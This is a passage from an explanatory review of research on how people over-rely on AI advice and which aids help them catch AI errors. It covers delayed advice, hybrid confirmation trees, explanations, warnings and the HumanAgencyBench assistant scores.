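The figures are only correlations, because nobody assigned users to produce a document or to clarify a goal. They don't establish that people who set clear goals feel they have done their part and stop checking. Anthropic offers several other explanations. A polished document may look finished, so people see less need to question it. People may ask for documents and programs more often when appearance or function matters more than factual precision. They may also check the result somewhere else, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, which the conversation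 wouldn't record.

The figures also compare kinds of conversation, not people who clarified their goals with people who didn't. Imagine 100 conversations that produce documents and 100 that don't:

| | Users who clarified their goal | Of these, checked facts | Users who didn't | Of these, checked facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 60 | 6 (10%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| No documents | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |

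Users in the document conversations clarify their goals more often (60 versus 40) and check facts less often (8 versus 14), which is the pattern Anthropic found. But in both kinds of conversation, users who clarify their goals are twice as likely to check facts.

Anthropic's data provide some evidence that good habits go together. When users built on Claude's first answer instead of accepting it and moving on, they were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context. But those conversations may also have been longer, which would have given users more chances to show any of the habits Anthropic counted.

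## Which aids help people catch errors

People forget good habits or skip them when busy, so researchers have tested aids that designers can build into a tool or an organisation can make part of its routine. These include delays, warnings, explanations and rules for combining a person's answer with the AI's. An aid can reduce over-reliance by improving discrimination (d′), or just by raising the acceptance threshold (c), which makes people reject more correct answers too.

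Suppose people follow 80% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With a warning label, they follow 60% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. With a link to the source, they follow 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers would prefer the label. But d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is 0.6 both without an aid and with the label, and 1.1 with the link. The label only makes people less willing to follow any answer, so they also follow a quarter fewer right ones.

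### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing functions into research on AI advice. The idea came from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can make doctors reconsider a first impression. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In three versions of the task, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before it appeared, or wait 30 seconds for it.

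These versions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

Agudo and colleagues tested answering first as the only aid. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a guide to working with AI, 150 participants judged cases either before or after seeing advice from a simulated AI. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse than the others when it was right. This looks more like greater reluctance to accept the AI's advice than a better ability to tell whether it was right. Answering first didn't improve that ability in the re-arrest predictions that Guo and colleagues re-analysed either.

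*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that varied the timing of AI advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, a more realistic rate than in most experiments on over-reliance.

In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, and they asked for it on 26.5% of pairs. They followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. But they made more mistakes on pairs where the AI was right and they hadn't asked, so their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

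In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask how similar it had rated the two faces. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). But wrong verdicts were rare, so only about 12% of the verdicts they asked about were wrong. They agreed with the AI less often after asking, which made them less accurate when it was right.

The last experiment, with 86 people, compared advice shown at once with advice shown only when it contradicted the person's own first answer.

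| Share of all pairs | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more good advice. The second part holds for cases where people first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice, which they rejected 41% of the time. Across all pairs, though, people who saw the advice later rejected correct advice less often than people who saw it at once, because most had already reached the right answer alone.

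Delaying the advice didn't make people better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If every final answer that matched the AI's counts as following it, d′, which measures this ability, was about 2.1 with immediate advice and 2.0 with delayed. The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. People made the same mistake as the AI on about a quarter of the pairs it got wrong, and an aid that appears only when the person and the AI disagree can't catch those errors.

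### Keeping the judgements separate

An organisation can go further and never show the AI's answer to the people who decide. *Beyond AI advice* tests one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. Suppose Ana and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise Ben answers without AI, and his answer is final.

Imagine that the AI is right 80% of the time, Ana and Ben are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions:

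- Ana and the AI are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. They agree on these 62, so Ben isn't needed.
- They disagree on the other 38, and Ben gets about 27 of those right.
- The final answer is right on about 83 questions, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 70 for Ana alone.

Now suppose Ana sees the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers, and makes the final decision. The AI is right on 24 of the 38 disagreements and Ana is right on 14. In the data behind the study, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates, Ana would settle about 19 of the 38 disagreements correctly and finish with 75 right answers. Her d′ would be only about 0.4. Her c would be about 0.6, which means she is too reluctant to take advice from an AI that is better than she is.

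Ben helps because he has a chance of correcting either Ana or the AI. If he always sided with the AI, the final score would be 80, the same as the AI's, and if he always sided with Ana, it would be 70. In either case he would add nothing, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

The researchers applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. For each case, the researchers simulated the decision of every possible pair of people, using the AI's answer and the answers those people had given without AI. They compared the results with those of people who received the AI's advice.

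The procedure was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, but it was worse at catching the AI's errors, and was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the deciding person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because questions that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The example with Ana and Ben was too optimistic because it treated their mistakes as independent, which made Ben equally reliable on every disagreement.

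So the procedure helps people make better use of a good AI, but it doesn't help them detect its mistakes. It would be a poor choice where missing an AI error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer. It is also a poor choice when people are much less accurate than the AI. On one set of hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so accepting all its answers would have worked better.

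*Judge first, then ask* cites this study to recommend writing down one's own answer before looking at the AI's. The study only weakly supports this, because in six of the ten datasets the people who received advice had already judged the same cases without it. They still did worse than the procedure, which also used the judgement of another person who hadn't seen the AI's answer. Someone working alone can get a similar benefit by checking a source, and the guide sensibly suggests settling a disagreement with a document or a colleague instead of arguing with the chatbot.

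### Starting a longer task without AI

Writing a report or weighing a proposal takes many small judgements, and a chatbot can influence them from the start. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city councillor and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

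Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy they were, and lost points for faults such as invented claims. The average scores were:

| Time allowed | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
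|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

When people had only 10 minutes, those who started alone and got the chatbot late did clearly worse than those who had it early or throughout. In 38% of cases, they couldn't use it effectively in the time left.

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot had higher average scores, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. There is better evidence that they made more use of the extra time, because they scored 3 to 4 points higher than similar groups with 10 minutes. People who had the chatbot from the start scored only about 1 point higher with the extra time.

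People who had 30 minutes and late access to the chatbot also wrote less one-sided essays than people without a chatbot, although their essays contained about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people in this group had argued only against the offer until the chatbot became available, and then added an average of about two arguments in favour.

The experiment provides little evidence about catching false answers, because Zhi and colleagues found no cases in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The closest measure is how well people judged the documents' trustworthiness. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout rated 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people who never had it. Those with the chatbot may have read the documents less closely because it could summarise them.

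### Explanations and visible reasoning

*Beyond AI advice* also examined 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no consistent improvement over plain advice in d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave only the diagnosis. Explanations should help, because a wrong answer should need a worse argument, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

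Many chatbots now also display some of the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted which job candidates a company would hire. They saw ratings for education and experience for all 40 candidates. For the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this rating. Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final prediction. They earned money for each correct prediction.

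People were more likely to accept advice from an AI that lacked the most important fact when they also saw its reasoning. With the extra rating, they ended up agreeing with the AI on 77.3% of candidates when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when the reasoning was long.

The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. Part of the difference may instead have arisen because people who saw reasoning had less room to improve. They had already been slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when deferring to the AI was sensible. The higher agreement with the AI is more direct evidence of over-reliance, and it occurred even though everyone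 had answered first.

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that their lease allows a dog. If it explains that modern leases usually allow pets, the explanation sounds reasonable whether or not this lease does. If it instead cites clause 14 on page 6, the tenant can read the clause in a few seconds and catch a wrong answer without knowing any housing law.

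*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) cites research showing that people won't engage with an explanation that takes more mental effort than the task itself. Citations can reduce that effort, but only if people read the cited sources. Even then, a source can seem to support a wrong answer, as some sources did to the dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

### Warnings and signs of doubt

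Bo, Wan and Anderson also compared three aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the reasoning questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group read an argument that led to an answer without stating it. For reasoning questions on which people had first disagreed with the AI, the published rates give these values of d′ and c:

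| Aid | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The highlighting mainly raised people's threshold. Out of 100 disagreements with half the advice wrong, people with highlighting would follow nine fewer wrong answers and reject seven more right ones. If only ten of the 100 pieces of advice were wrong, they would follow about two fewer wrong answers and reject 13 more right ones. (The drop in following right advice could be due to chance, so the true cost may be smaller.)

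The reminder seems to have improved discrimination on the reasoning questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it couldn't show people which answers were wrong. It would have had to make them examine the advice more carefully, yet they spent about as long on the advice as people without the reminder. There were only two reasoning questions, the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues didn't correct for testing several aids. The reminder didn't clearly improve discrimination on the jars, so it may not work in general.

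In the jar task, leaving the answer unstated meant that people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. This made them less likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was helpful, apparently because many decided it wasn't worth the effort. They moved towards helpful estimates 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people given plain advice, and towards unhelpful ones 57% of the time, compared with 85%. Both groups were about equally able to tell helpful estimates from unhelpful ones, with a d′ of about 0.3.

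A signal can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between them. The highlighting varied, but a low probability for a word doesn't necessarily mean that the claim is doubtful, because a model may split probability between "big" and "large" while describing something that is certainly true. The probability that a whole answer is right is more useful. Steyvers and colleagues found that people distinguished right from wrong answers better when a model's tone matched that probability. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to measure reliably for language models than for older systems that predict a single outcome.

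Signals about individual cases may also help professionals. The traffic lights and ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues seem to have helped doctors, but those doctors also saw the AI's general test scores, which may have made some of the difference.

People's own doubt is unlikely to make up for a missing signal. On the reasoning questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they made the right choice.

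### How the assistant itself behaves

An AI can also prevent some errors by asking for clarification instead of guessing. When a question is incomplete, like those Sadi and colleagues used, the model can ask which chief the user means, so the user doesn't have to notice a wrong guess.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured whether assistants behave in ways that support people's control over their own choices. They used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. They sent these to 25 models and had another model mark the replies by deducting points for faults. Three of the behaviours bear on catching errors:

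- **Asking clarifying questions.** The user leaves out a crucial detail. Models averaged 24% of the available marks, and 12 older models scored below 10%. Four newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%.
- **Correcting misinformation.** The user sends a paragraph with one false claim in it and doesn't ask for anything. Models averaged 40%. Typically they neither repeated the false claim nor pointed it out.
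- **Encouraging learning.** A student asks for guidance without the answer. Models averaged 34%, and a typical reply worked through the problem and then gave the answer anyway.

These scores come from models more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current assistants. But they show that such behaviour doesn't improve steadily as models become more capable. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining to act as a user's partner or personal adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

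People also disagree about what supporting a user's choices means. In one test, the user cares a lot about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and money. Models lost marks for steering the user towards the money. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, although they had the highest scores overall. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people mark some of the replies, and individual markers often disagreed. They warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

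HumanAgencyBench doesn't measure whether real users catch more errors with a high-scoring assistant. There is a little evidence from other research that guiding questions help people, including a weak link with spotting fake news in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues. But withholding an answer can lead people to ignore good advice, as it did in the jar study. Clarifying questions are easier to justify because the model needs the user's reply to answer well.

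### What the aids cost

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs also helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. Such people already seem somewhat harder to persuade, so aids that demand more thought may be least useful to the people who most need help.

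In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate, people who had to work out the AI's estimate for a jar spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were given it. The reminder took almost no time, but it may stop working if people learn to ignore it, as hospital staff and others do when they hear frequent false alarms. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reminder under every answer is unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially common.

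Keeping judgements separate takes extra work. The procedure in *Beyond AI advice* needed another person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Among expert endoscopists, it needed about 200 extra judgements per 1,000 cases and produced about 22 more correct diagnoses, or about one for every nine extra judgements. For deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, each additional correct answer took more than 100 extra judgements.

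The procedure's accuracy also depends on who the extra person is. When participants from the weakest third were paired with someone from the strongest third, the procedure was 17 points more accurate than giving the weaker participants AI advice, but it was about 1 point less accurate when they were paired with another weak participant. A clinic could therefore let junior doctors make the initial judgements and ask a senior doctor only about cases where the junior doctor and the AI disagree, although the senior doctor would never see cases where both had made the same mistake.

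Designers can also try to use an aid only when it is likely to help. *Judge first, then ask* describes a 2026 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which systems learned when to show a full recommendation, part of one or none. These systems worked better than ones that gave the same support every time.
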